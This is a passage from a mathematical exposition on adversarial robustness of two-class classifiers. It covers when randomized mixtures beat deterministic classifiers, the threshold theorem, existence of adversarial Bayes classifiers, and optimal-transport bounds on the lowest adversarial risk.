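Mixing boundaries on a line can help when attacks are penalized, even if it does not help when they are unpenalized. The same mechanism underlies the second theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which concerns the penalized game with two classes. Let $h_1$ be any deterministic classifier and $h_2$ the defender's best response to an optimal attack on $h_1$. Under the mass penalty, a mixture that draws $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ with probability $1-\alpha$ has a strictly lower worst-case loss than $h_1$ whenever $\alpha$ is greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

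The two normal distributions illustrate this. Let $h_1$ have its boundary at 0, with a budget of 0.5 and $\lambda=0.5$. The proof needs only the part of the best response that relabels the strip on one side of the boundary. Relabeling the inputs between 0 and 0.5 as −1 gives a second classifier with its boundary at 0.5. Let the two classifiers have weights 0.8 and 0.2, respectively.

An attack that fools only the second classifier now gains 0.2 and costs 0.5, so the adversary doesn't make it. An attack that fools only the first gains 0.8 and costs 0.5, so the adversary still makes it, but earns 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it earned against $h_1$ alone. These are the adversary's best net payoffs on the inputs that matter:

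| Input | Against $h_1$ | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Label +1, between 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label +1, between 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Label −1, between 0 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Label −1, between −0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first row contains the inputs that the second classifier newly exposes, and the penalty protects them. In the second row, the adversary can still cross 0 and fool both classifiers. In the last two rows, the defender's loss falls by 0.2 per input. These inputs make up 12% of the data, so the overall worst-case loss falls from 0.234 to 0.209. The error rate, which doesn't deduct the penalty, also falls, from 0.309 to 0.284.

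Without the penalty, the adversary would also attack the inputs in the first row. The same attack would then be best against both boundaries, so the matching penny gap would be zero and the mixture's risk would be 0.8 × 0.309 + 0.2 × 0.329 = 0.313, slightly worse than the 0.309 of $h_1$ alone. Even the equilibrium mixture of the penalized game, with boundaries at −0.25 and 0.25, has adversarial risk 0.314 without the penalty. The theorem is therefore consistent with Pydi and Jog's result that the unpenalized two-class game has a pure equilibrium.

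In the proof, the defender gains $1-\alpha$ on each input labeled −1 that lies in the relabeled strip or that the adversary could move into it. Since $1-\alpha$ has to be smaller than the penalty $\lambda$, this gain disappears as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

Pinot and colleagues prove a similar result for the norm penalty, which is small for short moves. The defender has to relabel a narrower strip, leaving a margin $\delta$ between it and the previously safe inputs, so that moving one of those inputs into the strip incurs a penalty of at least $\lambda\delta$. The second classifier's weight must be less than $\lambda\delta$, which is 0.125 when $\lambda=0.5$ and $\delta=0.25$.

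The theorem has the same exceptions as the result on pure equilibria, such as a constant classifier. It also shows only that each deterministic classifier is beaten by some mixture, which may depend on the classifier. In the example, a single mixture beats them all, because the boundary at 0 is optimal among deterministic classifiers and none of them can match the mixture's 0.209.

### How much two or three classifiers can gain

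When attacks are free and the mixture has only two members, the best weights follow from a short calculation. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the members' adversarial risks, and let $m$ be the share of the data on which the adversary can fool either classifier but not both at once. If the first has weight $p$, the gap on these inputs is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so the mixture's risk is

$$p\,\eta_1+(1-p)\,\eta_2-m\min(p,1-p).$$

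As a function of $p$, this is two straight lines that meet at $p=1/2$, so its minimum is at 0, 1/2 or 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that mixing helps if and only if

$$m>|\eta_1-\eta_2|,$$

and that the even mixture is then the unique optimum, with risk $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-m)$. In the four-point example, $\eta_1=\eta_2=1/3$ and $m=1/6$, which again gives 1/4.

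Since $m$ cannot exceed either risk, mixing never helps if one classifier's risk is at least twice the other's. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that $m$ tends to be small for neural networks because a perturbation that fools one network often fools another.

Dbouk and Shanbhag apply these limits to a defense that Pinot and colleagues built on their theorem. It mixes an adversarially trained network with a second network that, according to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an adversary can always fool. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a mixture with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 46% for the first network alone. If the second network is always vulnerable, the mixture's accuracy is at most 48%, because the adversary can cause an error with probability at least 0.8 on the 54% of images where it can fool the first network and at least 0.2 on the rest. The attacks used in the test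 must then have missed some errors.

With three classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the defender needs to compare only ten sets of weights:

- all the weight on one classifier (three ways)
- 1/2 on each of two classifiers (three ways)
- 1/2 on one classifier and 1/4 on each of the others (three ways)
- 1/3 on each

The risk is again made of flat pieces, which now meet where two weights are equal or where one weight equals the sum of the other two. Uneven weights can give a lower risk than even ones. Suppose that on half of the data a perturbation can fool either the first classifier alone or the other two together. On the other half, no perturbation fools the first classifier, but one can fool either the second or the third, though not both. The individual risks are 1/2, 1 and 1. No mixture of two of them has a risk below 1/2, and neither does the even mixture of all three, but weights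 of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give a risk of 3/8.

For $M$ classifiers with risks $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, every mixture satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(\mu)\;\le\;\eta_M.$$

The lower bound holds because the adversary can always fool the most heavily weighted classifier among those that are vulnerable at an input. If all the risks are equal, $M$ classifiers can therefore reduce the risk by at most a factor of $M$, as $M$ of the boundaries around the disk do. If the risks are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the lower bound is 0.2, and the third classifier does not lower it. The individual risks alone cannot give tighter bounds, but a mixture of a particular set of classifiers may not reach the lower bound.

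The upper limit means that a mixture is never worse than its worst member. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that deterministic ensembles, which average their members' scores and output the label with the highest average, don't have this guarantee.

### Randomizing evenly or not at all

The choice between an even mixture and no mixture also arises in an older model without a perturbation budget. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) considered an attacker who observes how a defender classifies many inputs and tries to reconstruct the classifier. The defender uses one classifier with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, and the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs. The attacker's best reconstruction is whichever classifier the defender uses more often, and it is wrong with probability $\Delta\min(p,1-p)$.

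If the defender wants this error to be high and its own error rate to be low, the objective again consists of two straight lines that meet at $p=1/2$. Apart from ties, the defender should either randomize evenly or always use the more accurate classifier. An even mixture is better when the classifiers disagree often, when their error rates are similar, or when the defender gains a lot from the attacker's mistakes.

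Vorobeychik and Li then modeled what the attacker does with the reconstruction. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an input that fools one of the two classifiers. The attack succeeds for certain if the defender draws that classifier and with probability $1-\Delta$ if the defender draws the other. If the defender draws one classifier with probability $p$, targeting it succeeds with probability $1-\Delta+p\Delta$, and targeting the other succeeds with probability $1-p\Delta$. The defender minimizes the larger of the two by choosing $p=1/2$, whatever the classifiers' error rates.

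The resulting success rate is $1-\Delta/2$. Two classifiers that each err on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Oddly, less accurate classifiers could disagree more, which would lower the attack's success rate. Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using bad classifiers and treat this result as a limitation of considering only targeted attacks. The model also assumes that the attacker targets one classifier at a time. If the attacker can find an input that fools both, randomizing doesn't help.

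Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the defender usually does best by using only the more accurate classifier. In the simplest version, the attack spoils a fixed share of inputs whichever classifier the defender draws, so the draw affects accuracy only on the rest. But if the attacker always attacks the classifier it sees more often, the defender may randomize evenly to get it to attack the one that is harder to attack. And if the attacker can tell which inputs a classifier gets right, the best $p$ may lie strictly between 0 and 1/2, at the point where the attacker is indifferent between its two targets, although Vorobeychik and Li expect this to be uncommon.

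## Replacing a randomized two-class classifier by a deterministic one

In the four-point example, an even mixture of two linear classifiers has adversarial risk 1/4, while no single linear classifier does better than 1/3. But a deterministic classifier that outputs +1 only where both of the mixture's members do has adversarial risk 0. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that when there are two classes and attacks carry no penalty, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one with equal or lower adversarial risk. This deterministic classifier often lies outside the base set and may take longer to run.

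### The threshold theorem

When the labels are +1 and −1, a randomized classifier is defined by the probability $h(x)$ that it predicts +1 on each input $x$. Its expected 0-1 loss is $h(x)$ on an input labeled −1 and $1-h(x)$ on an input labeled +1. For each level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let the cut $h^\alpha$ be the deterministic classifier that predicts +1 where $h(x)>\alpha$ and −1 elsewhere.

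Let $x$ be an input with label −1, and let $s$ be the supremum of $h$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The worst-case loss of $h$ at $x$ is $s$. The cut at level $\alpha$ errs at $x'$ when $h(x')>\alpha$, so the adversary can make it err exactly when $\alpha<s$. These levels make up a fraction $s$ of the interval $[0,1]$.

If $x$ has label +1, let $m$ be the infimum of $h$ over the points the adversary can reach from $x$. The worst-case loss is then $1-m$. A cut errs at $x'$ when $h(x')\le\alpha$, so the adversary can fool every cut with $\alpha>m$ and none with $\alpha<m$. The share of levels at which it can fool the cut is therefore $1-m$, whether or not it can do so at $\alpha=m$.

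In both cases the worst-case loss of $h$ equals the share of cuts that the adversary can fool. Averaging over the data, and exchanging that average with the one over levels, gives

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

The risk of $h$ is the average risk of its cuts, and at least one cut has risk no greater than this average. So some level $\alpha^*$ satisfies $R_\varepsilon(h^{\alpha^*})\le R_\varepsilon(h)$, which proves the theorem.

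Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state the formula as an equality only when $h$ is continuous or takes finitely many values, and as an inequality otherwise. The inequality is enough for the theorem, but equality holds for every measurable $h$, because for each input the only level in doubt is $\alpha=m$, and a single level does not affect the integral.

The matching penny gap also explains the result. A defender who draws $\alpha$ uniformly at random and uses the cut $h^\alpha$ answers +1 with probability $h(x)$, so every randomized classifier is a mixture of its own cuts. The +1 regions of the cuts are nested, like those of parallel decision boundaries, so one direction of attack is best against all of them and the gap is zero.

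### Cutting the mixtures from the examples

In the three-point example, the even mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ has $h(x)=1/2$ to the left of −1/2 and to the right of 1/2, and $h(x)=0$ in between. It has two different cuts:

- For $\alpha<1/2$, the cut answers +1 wherever $h_1$ or $h_2$ does. The adversary can move the data at 0 to either side and the data at −1 and +1 to 0, so the risk is 1.
- For $\alpha\ge1/2$, the cut answers +1 only where both do, which is nowhere. This is the constant classifier −1, which errs only on the half of the data with label +1, so its risk is 1/2.

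The average is 3/4, the risk of the mixture. The better cut is missing from the base set. The same calculation for the four-point example gives:

| Example | Each member | Even mixture | +1 if either member answers +1 | +1 only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three points | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four points | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the four-point example, the last classifier outputs +1 inside a wedge between the two lines. The tip of the wedge is slightly farther from $(0,-2)$ than the adversary can move a point.

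If the members' +1 regions are $A$ and $B$, the two cuts have the regions $A\cup B$ and $A\cap B$. Since a mixture's risk is at most the average of its members' risks, it follows that

$$R_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+R_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\le R_\varepsilon(A)+R_\varepsilon(B).$$

This property is called submodularity. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, had already derived it geometrically for an adversary who can move each input by less than $\varepsilon$. They write the adversarial risk as the ordinary risk plus the share of correctly classified data within reach of the boundary, which behaves like a perimeter of the +1 region. To make the minimization convex, they replace regions by functions with values between 0 and 1 and prove that this does not lower the minimum. Such a function is a randomized classifier, so their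 proof reaches the same conclusion by a different method. They also recover optimal regions from the level sets of an optimal function. This works because, by the integral formula, almost all cuts must have the same risk as $h$ if none has a lower risk.

### Where the proof needs two classes and free attacks

The proof relies on having only two classes to reduce $h$ to a single number per input, the probability of predicting +1. An adversary attacking an input labeled −1 tries to raise this number, which helps against every threshold. With three labels, the predicted probabilities can no longer be ordered by a single number, and the theorem can fail.

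The proof also requires that attacks carry no penalty. Suppose that the adversary incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each input it moves, as under the mass penalty, and take an input labeled −1 where $h(x)=a$ and the highest value of $h$ within reach is $s$. Against $h$, moving the input gains $s-a$ minus the penalty, so the adversary earns $a+\max(0,s-a-\lambda)$. Against the cuts taken one at a time, a share $a$ already err, and the adversary can fool a further share $s-a$ for a net gain of $1-\lambda$ each, so it earns $a+(1-\lambda)(s-a)$ on average. This is never smaller and usually larger, because the adversary can move the input only for the cuts where doing so yields a net gain, whereas against the mixture it must make one decision for all the cuts. The average over the cuts is then an upper bound on the mixture's loss, so it no longer guarantees that some cut is as good as the mixture.

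The two normal distributions with means 1 and −1 show the difference the penalty makes. The equilibrium mixture has boundaries at −0.25 and 0.25, and its two cuts are the two classifiers it mixes. With the penalty at $\lambda=0.5$, the worst-case loss is 0.166 for the mixture and 0.240 for each cut. Without the penalty, the mixture and both cuts have the same risk, 0.314.

### Weighted votes

For a mixture of $M$ classifiers with weights $p_1,\dots,p_M$, $h(x)$ is the total weight of the classifiers that output +1. A cut is therefore a weighted vote that outputs +1 when $h(x) > \alpha$. The weights have at most $2^M$ different subset sums, so there are at most $2^M$ different cuts. With equal weights, only $M$ cuts matter, one for each number of votes required, and the mixture's risk is the unweighted average of the risks of these $M$ cuts.

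The best rule is not always a simple majority; in the four-point example, it requires unanimity. In the example where $M$ boundaries touch a disk at different points, the adversary can change at most one vote. Every rule that requires fewer than $M$ votes for the correct label therefore has risk 0, while the unanimous rule has risk 1. The average risk over the $M$ rules is $1/M$, as before.

### Smoothing with an adjustable threshold

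Suppose instead that the defender adds random noise to the input and then applies a fixed classifier. Then $h(x)$ is the probability that the noisy input is classified as +1. Thresholding $h$ at $\alpha=1/2$ gives the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, and other values of $\alpha$ give the same method with a different threshold. The theorem guarantees that, for some threshold, the resulting classifier is at least as robust as classifying a single noisy draw. Noise added to a network's weights works the same way.

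Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude more loosely that randomized smoothing is at least as robust as noise injection. With the threshold fixed at 1/2, this can be false. In the earlier example on the line, with 60% of the data at 0.5 and 40% at −0.5, smoothing errs on every attacked input, while a single noisy draw errs with probability 0.69. Standard normal noise gives $h(x)=\Phi(x)$, and the adversary can bring every input to the wrong side at distance 0.5 from the boundary, so the cuts have these risks:

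| Threshold $\alpha$ | Errors under attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Data labeled −1 | 0.4 |
| Between 0.31 and 0.69 | All data | 1 |
| Above 0.69 | Data labeled +1 | 0.6 |

Standard smoothing falls in the middle row. A threshold of 0.3 instead gives the lowest risk that any classifier can achieve here.

### Base sets in which mixing never helps

If the base set already contains the cuts of every mixture, the defender gains nothing by mixing. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for finite mixtures, which is that the +1 regions of the classifiers in the base set are closed under union and intersection.

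This is enough because, for any finite mixture and any level below 1, the cut outputs +1 exactly where all members of some group with total weight above that level output +1. Its region is therefore a union of intersections of the members' regions, so the cut is in the base set by the closure condition. By the threshold theorem, one of these cuts is at least as robust as the mixture.

The set of all measurable classifiers satisfies the condition. Any two optimal classifiers in this set therefore have a matching penny gap of zero at almost every input, since otherwise their mixture would beat them. Any family of nested regions also satisfies the condition, including thresholds on a line and the parallel boundaries of the previous section. The set of signs of continuous functions, which Pinot and colleagues let their defender use, satisfies it too, because the maximum and minimum of two continuous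 functions are continuous.

Linear classifiers in the plane don't satisfy the condition, because two half-planes can intersect in a wedge, which is not a half-plane. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't either, because a network that computes the minimum of two others has to be larger than they are.

The condition is not necessary. If we add only the constant classifier −1 to $h_1$ and $h_2$, the resulting set does not include the union of their regions. Still, no mixture of the three has a lower risk than the constant, because no classifier in that example has a risk below 1/2.

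### What the replacement costs

A defender may reasonably object that the theorem compares classifiers of different sizes. A mixture of $M$ networks runs only one of them per input, while a vote generally has to run all $M$. In the four-point example, a defender who can evaluate only one linear function per input has a risk of 1/3 without randomizing and 1/4 with randomizing. The wedge has a risk of 0 but requires two evaluations per input.

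Dbouk and Shanbhag measured this difference on CIFAR-10. A deterministic ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had 52.2% accuracy under attack and needed 4.4 billion operations per image. A randomized ensemble of four such networks had 52.1% and needed 1.1 billion, with the same memory. A single adversarially trained network that used as much computation per image as the randomized ensemble had 48.7%. On clean images, the deterministic ensemble was more accurate, at 85.1% against 83.5%. This experiment doesn't test the theorem, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the two ensembles contained differently trained networks. But it does support the objection that randomizing can add several percentage points of accuracy under attack when computation per input is the binding limit.

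If more computation is available, it can be used for a larger network instead of a vote. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found that one such network, trained adversarially, can match a deterministic ensemble in both accuracy under attack and computation at inference.

The objection that the replacement is harder to train is weaker because the defender can cut a mixture that is already trained. Finding the best level also takes little computation. For each test input, the defender searches for the highest reachable value of $h$ if the label is −1 and the lowest if it is +1. These values determine the risk of every cut, so the defender need not attack each cut separately. However, if the search misses the worst points, the estimated risks will be too low. A richer set of classifiers may also need more data to train well, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave open how much more complex the cuts are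 than the base set.

A deterministic replacement also spares the defender from having to keep a draw secret or limit the adversary's retries.

### A majority vote over pre-drawn noise

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) removes the randomness differently. The defender draws the noise $t$ times in advance, reuses these draws for every input, and outputs the majority of the $t$ resulting labels. The adversary may know the draws.

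Let $e(x,y)$ be the randomized classifier's error probability at the worst allowed perturbation of $x$. Suppose that it is at most $1/2-\eta$ for some margin $\eta>0$, and that the adversary has only $N$ perturbations to choose from. At any one of them, the chance that at least half of the draws give a wrong answer is at most $e^{-2\eta^2t}$. The chance that this happens at any of the $N$ perturbations is at most $N$ times as large, and a large enough $t$ makes it negligible. Ahmadi and colleagues set $t=(100/\eta^2)\log(N/\delta)$ and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draws, the vote satisfies

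$$R_\varepsilon(\text{vote})\;\le\;\delta+\Pr\big[e(x,y)\ge\tfrac12-\eta\big]\;\le\;\delta+\frac{2R_\varepsilon(h)}{1-2\eta}.$$

This guarantee is weaker than the threshold theorem, because the risk can double. If the randomized classifier errs with probability slightly above 1/2 on some inputs, the majority vote errs on all of them. The bound is useless for the three-point mixture, because every input has a worst-case error probability of at least 1/2. However, the argument works for any number of classes, because a label with more than half of the votes always wins.

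The number of draws is also a problem in theory. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so $N$ can be as large as $17^{3072}$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula requires about 87 million draws. The proof also works if the constant 100 is replaced by 1, but that still requires about 870,000 draws.

The worst-case requirement makes this replacement demanding. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) uses a less demanding method for predictions without an adversary. It divides the inputs into low-probability regions and fixes the random choices in each one. This preserves averages over inputs, but an adversary could search the nearby regions for one where the fixed choice is wrong.

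In practice, Ahmadi and colleagues used 11 draws. They started from a defense by Dong and Xu that draws new random filters for a network's first layer at every use. Ahmadi and colleagues instead fixed 11 sets of filters, trained a separate network for each, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a majority vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defense on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | 11 fixed draws | 30 fresh draws |
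|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| One gradient step | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed version did slightly better throughout, but its networks benefited from training with their own filters, which the theorem does not cover. The accuracies under attack are probably too high. AutoAttack is normally much stronger than a single gradient step, yet it caused fewer errors than that step against both defenses, so it must have missed some perturbations that would have worked.

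## When an optimal deterministic classifier exists for two classes

The threshold theorem shows that, with two classes and free attacks, any randomized classifier can be replaced by a deterministic one that is at least as robust. It does not show whether any classifier reaches the lowest possible risk. None did in the earlier example with thresholds on a line, but only because the base set lacked one classifier. A minimum might therefore always exist when the defender can use every measurable classifier. A deterministic classifier that reaches this minimum is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, after the ordinary Bayes classifier, which has the lowest error rate without an adversary.

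If the data sit at finitely many points, existence is easy to prove. The adversarial risk depends only on at which of these points the adversary can cause an error, so it has finitely many possible values, and one of them is the lowest. Existence is harder to prove for other data. The ordinary Bayes classifier gives each input its more common label. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) explain in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* that this method fails under attack because the loss at one input depends on the classifier's answers at every input within the adversary's reach.

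### Measuring the worst-case loss

Let $A$ be the region where a two-class classifier answers +1, let $A^c$ be the rest of the input space, and let $A^\varepsilon$ be the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of some point of $A$. The adversary can fool the classifier on a −1 input exactly when the input lies in $A^\varepsilon$, and on a +1 input exactly when it lies in $(A^c)^\varepsilon$. If $P_-$ and $P_+$ give the share of all data that lies in a region and has label −1 or +1, then

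$$R_\varepsilon(A)=P_-(A^\varepsilon)+P_+\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\big).$$

This formula makes sense only if the expanded regions are measurable, meaning that each has a well-defined share of the data. The usual measurable sets are the Borel sets, which one can build from open sets by countably many operations. But $A^\varepsilon$ is a union of balls, one for each point of $A$, and usually uncountably many. It can therefore fail to be Borel even when $A$ is Borel.

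The expansion $A^\varepsilon$ is still a projection of a Borel set. The pairs $(x,a)$ with $a$ in $A$ and $d(x,a)\le\varepsilon$ form a Borel set, and dropping the second coordinate gives $A^\varepsilon$. Such projections are universally measurable, so every finite measure can assign them a size once it counts all subsets of its null sets as null. Pydi and Jog use this fact to define the risk of every Borel region. Awasthi and colleagues need slightly more, because their proof expands and shrinks regions repeatedly. They show that in Euclidean space the expansion of a universally measurable set is also universally measurable. They claimed this for every metric space in the first version of their paper, but withdrew that claim in the extended version.

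Bungert and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the adversary move inputs only by strictly less than $\varepsilon$. Expanded regions are then unions of open balls, which are open and therefore Borel. This restriction does not change a region's risk when both classes have densities, since the points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from a region have zero volume. It can change the risk a lot when the data are at isolated points. Suppose half of the data are at 0 with label −1, the other half are split equally between −2 and 2 with label +1, and the budget is 1. If the adversary cannot move inputs by exactly 1, the classifier that answers −1 strictly between −1 and 1 and +1 elsewhere has zero adversarial risk. If it can, the lowest possible risk is 1/2.

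### Limits of regions

A natural way to prove existence is to take regions $A_1,A_2,\dots$ whose risks approach the infimum, choose a convergent subsequence, and show that its limit is optimal. This argument can fail because a sequence of regions may have no convergent subsequence. For example, let $A_n$ consist of every second interval of length $2^{-n}$ on the line. For any subsequence, almost every point lies inside infinitely many of the regions and outside infinitely many others.

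Expansion removes this problem because $A_n^\varepsilon$ is the whole line once the stripes are narrower than $\varepsilon$. Awasthi and colleagues proved that any sequence of regions in Euclidean space has a subsequence whose expansions converge everywhere except on a set of zero volume. This holds because expanded regions are unions of balls of radius $\varepsilon$, and limits of such regions have boundaries of zero volume.

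Let $A$ be the set of points that belong to infinitely many regions of this subsequence. To see that $A$ is optimal, consider the two labels separately:

- A point of $A^\varepsilon$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a point that belongs to infinitely many $A_n$, so it belongs to infinitely many $A_n^\varepsilon$. If the −1 class has a density, the exceptional set of zero volume contains none of its data, and $P_-(A^\varepsilon)$ is at most the limit of $P_-(A_n^\varepsilon)$.
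- A point outside $A$ belongs to only finitely many $A_n$. Any point within $\varepsilon$ of it therefore lies in $(A_n^c)^\varepsilon$ for all large $n$. By Fatou's lemma, a standard inequality for limits of integrals, $P_+((A^c)^\varepsilon)$ is at most the lower limit of $P_+((A_n^c)^\varepsilon)$.

Adding the two bounds shows that the risk of $A$ is no higher than the infimum. Only one class needs a density, and it can be either one. The proof also gives a form of stability, since any sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the minimum has a subsequence that leads to an optimal classifier in this way.

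The 2021 conference version did not assume a density. The extended version adds this assumption to the theorem, but the text after it still states that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists "for any distribution". With the assumption, the theorem does not cover cases where both classes contain point masses, such as the three-point example.

### Points that only the adversary notices

Bungert and colleagues do cover point masses. They start with a weaker kind of convergence, which depends only on the classifier's average output over each part of the input space. In this sense the stripes converge to a function that equals 1/2 everywhere. Such a limit is a randomized classifier, and if it is optimal, so are almost all of the deterministic classifiers obtained by thresholding it.

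A classifier's value at a single point does not affect its averages, but the adversary can exploit it. Suppose a classifier outputs −1 everywhere except at one point $z$. Its averages are the same as those of the constant classifier −1, but the adversary can fool it on every −1 input within reach of $z$. Bungert and colleagues therefore first solve an easier problem, in which the adversary cannot use sets of points that are null under a chosen reference measure, and then modify the solution so that it solves the original problem.

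The data distribution would be a bad reference measure. If the two classes are at −1 and 1 and the budget is between 1 and 2, the adversary can move both to 0. The data distribution assigns no mass to 0, so using it as the reference measure would rule out this attack and give a lowest risk of 0 instead of 1/2. In Euclidean space, adding a normal distribution to the data distribution gives a suitable reference measure.

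If the ball around an input from the data has label +1 except on a null set, the repair gives the whole ball label +1. It treats balls that are almost entirely −1 in the same way. These labels never conflict when the balls are open, because two overlapping open balls share a smaller ball, which cannot be both almost entirely +1 and almost entirely −1. The repair fails for closed balls because they can touch at a single point.

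Pydi and Jog use a third method to prove that an optimal classifier exists for closed balls and arbitrary data in Euclidean space. They show that the share of a class in an expanded region is a 2-alternating capacity, a set function that is submodular and satisfies certain continuity conditions. Huber and Strassen studied such functions in 1973 in robust statistics, for testing between two hypotheses when neither distribution is known exactly. Their theory provides a least favorable pair of distributions and a test that is optimal both against that pair and in the worst case. In adversarial classification, the pair is an optimal attack and the test is an optimal classifier.

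A shorter argument is now possible because García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim proved that an optimal randomized classifier exists for closed balls in Euclidean space. With two classes, the threshold theorem turns that classifier into an optimal deterministic one.

| Source | Moves allowed | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | Up to and including $\varepsilon$ | Euclidean space with any norm, one class with a density | Optimal classifier |
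| Bungert and colleagues | Less than $\varepsilon$ | Many metric spaces, densities or finitely many points | Optimal classifier |
| Pydi and Jog | Up to and including $\varepsilon$ | Euclidean space, any data | Optimal classifier and optimal attack |
| Pydi and Jog | Up to and including $\varepsilon$ | Any complete separable space with midpoints | No duality gap, approximate equilibria |

### The lowest risk as a transport cost

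The value of the minimum has a simple formula. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the distributions of their inputs. A coupling $\pi$ pairs the mass of $p_+$ with the mass of $p_-$. Let $D$ be the least mass that any coupling must pair at a distance above $2\varepsilon$:

$$D=\min_\pi\ \pi\{(x,z):\ d(x,z)>2\varepsilon\}.$$

The lowest adversarial risk is then

$$\inf_A R_\varepsilon(A)=\tfrac12(1-D).$$

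Pydi and Jog credit this formula to their own 2019 paper and to one by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal from the same year.

No classifier can do better. If a +1 input and a −1 input are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, where a deterministic classifier is wrong about one of them. A randomized classifier does no better on the pair, because its two error probabilities at the midpoint add up to 1. Under the best coupling, such pairs make up a share $1-D$ of the mass, and each label accounts for half of the data, so the risk is at least $\tfrac12(1-D)$.

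The other direction uses Strassen's theorem, which states that

$$D=\sup_B\big[p_+(B)-p_-(B^{2\varepsilon})\big].$$

Some +1 inputs have no partners only when a group $B$ of +1 inputs has too few −1 inputs within $2\varepsilon$. The defender can protect such a group by answering +1 within $\varepsilon$ of $B$ and −1 everywhere else. The adversary then cannot fool the classifier on any +1 input in $B$, and can fool it on a −1 input only if that input is within $2\varepsilon$ of $B$. The risk is at most $\tfrac12[1-p_+(B)+p_-(B^{2\varepsilon})]$, and the best choices of $B$ bring this bound down to $\tfrac12(1-D)$.

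The formula agrees with the earlier examples:

| Example | Budget | $D$ | Lowest adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points on a line | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Four points in the plane | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal distributions with means 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 |

In the three-point example, the −1 data at 0 are at distance 1 from all the +1 data, so every coupling pairs points that are within 2 of each other. In the four-point example, every pair of points is more than 2 apart. For the normal distributions, the best $B$ is the half-line from 0.5 upward. It contains 69.1% of the +1 inputs, and its expansion by 1 contains 30.9% of the −1 inputs. The corresponding classifier outputs +1 within 0.5 of $B$, so its boundary is at 0. With a budget of 0, $D$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the share of their mass that does not overlap, and the formula gives the ordinary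 Bayes error.

Pydi and Jog extended Strassen's theorem to labels that are not equally common. The lowest risk is then the largest share of the data, all from the +1 class, that one can pair with an equal share of −1 data within $2\varepsilon$. In the example with 60% of the data at 0.5, 40% at −0.5 and a budget of 1, this share is 0.4.

The derivation needs a point within reach of both members of each pair. Euclidean space always has one, but other spaces may not. Suppose the input space has only two points, one for each class, 1 apart, and the budget is $\varepsilon=0.6$. The adversary cannot move either point, so the lowest risk is 0. But the points are less than $2\varepsilon=1.2$ apart, so $D=0$ and the formula gives 1/2. Pydi and Jog require midpoints for their minimax theorem but not for the transport formula, which also needs them.

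Pydi and Jog's 2019 paper calculates limits of this kind for several real data sets. A limit of zero for a finite data set is weak evidence that a robust classifier exists, because it shows only that no two examples with different labels in the set are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. New examples from the same source may well fall between them.

### Only the adversary may have to randomize

An adversary who moves first can also use the best coupling to attack optimally, by moving both points in every pair within $2\varepsilon$ of each other to their midpoint. Every classifier then has an error rate of at least $\tfrac12(1-D)$, while the optimal region keeps the risk at or below that value. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium with a deterministic classifier.

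Pydi and Jog call this equilibrium pure because the adversary's strategy in their game is an attacked distribution, which may send data at one point to several places. If a pure strategy has to be a map, which sends each point to a single place, the adversary may need a mixed strategy.

The example with label −1 at 0, label +1 at −2 and 2, and a budget of 1 shows this. All pairs of opposite labels are exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $D=0$ and the lowest risk is 1/2. The constant classifier +1 reaches it. The only coupling pairs half of the −1 data with the data at −2 and half with the data at 2, and the midpoints are −1 and 1. Let the adversary move the +1 data to −1 and 1. The outcome then depends on what it does with the data at 0:

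| Destination of the data at 0 | Defender's best reply | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One point strictly between −1 and 1 | −1 at that point, +1 elsewhere | 0 |
| All to 1 | −1 at 1, +1 elsewhere | 1/4 |
| Half to −1 and half to 1 | Any classifier | 1/2 |

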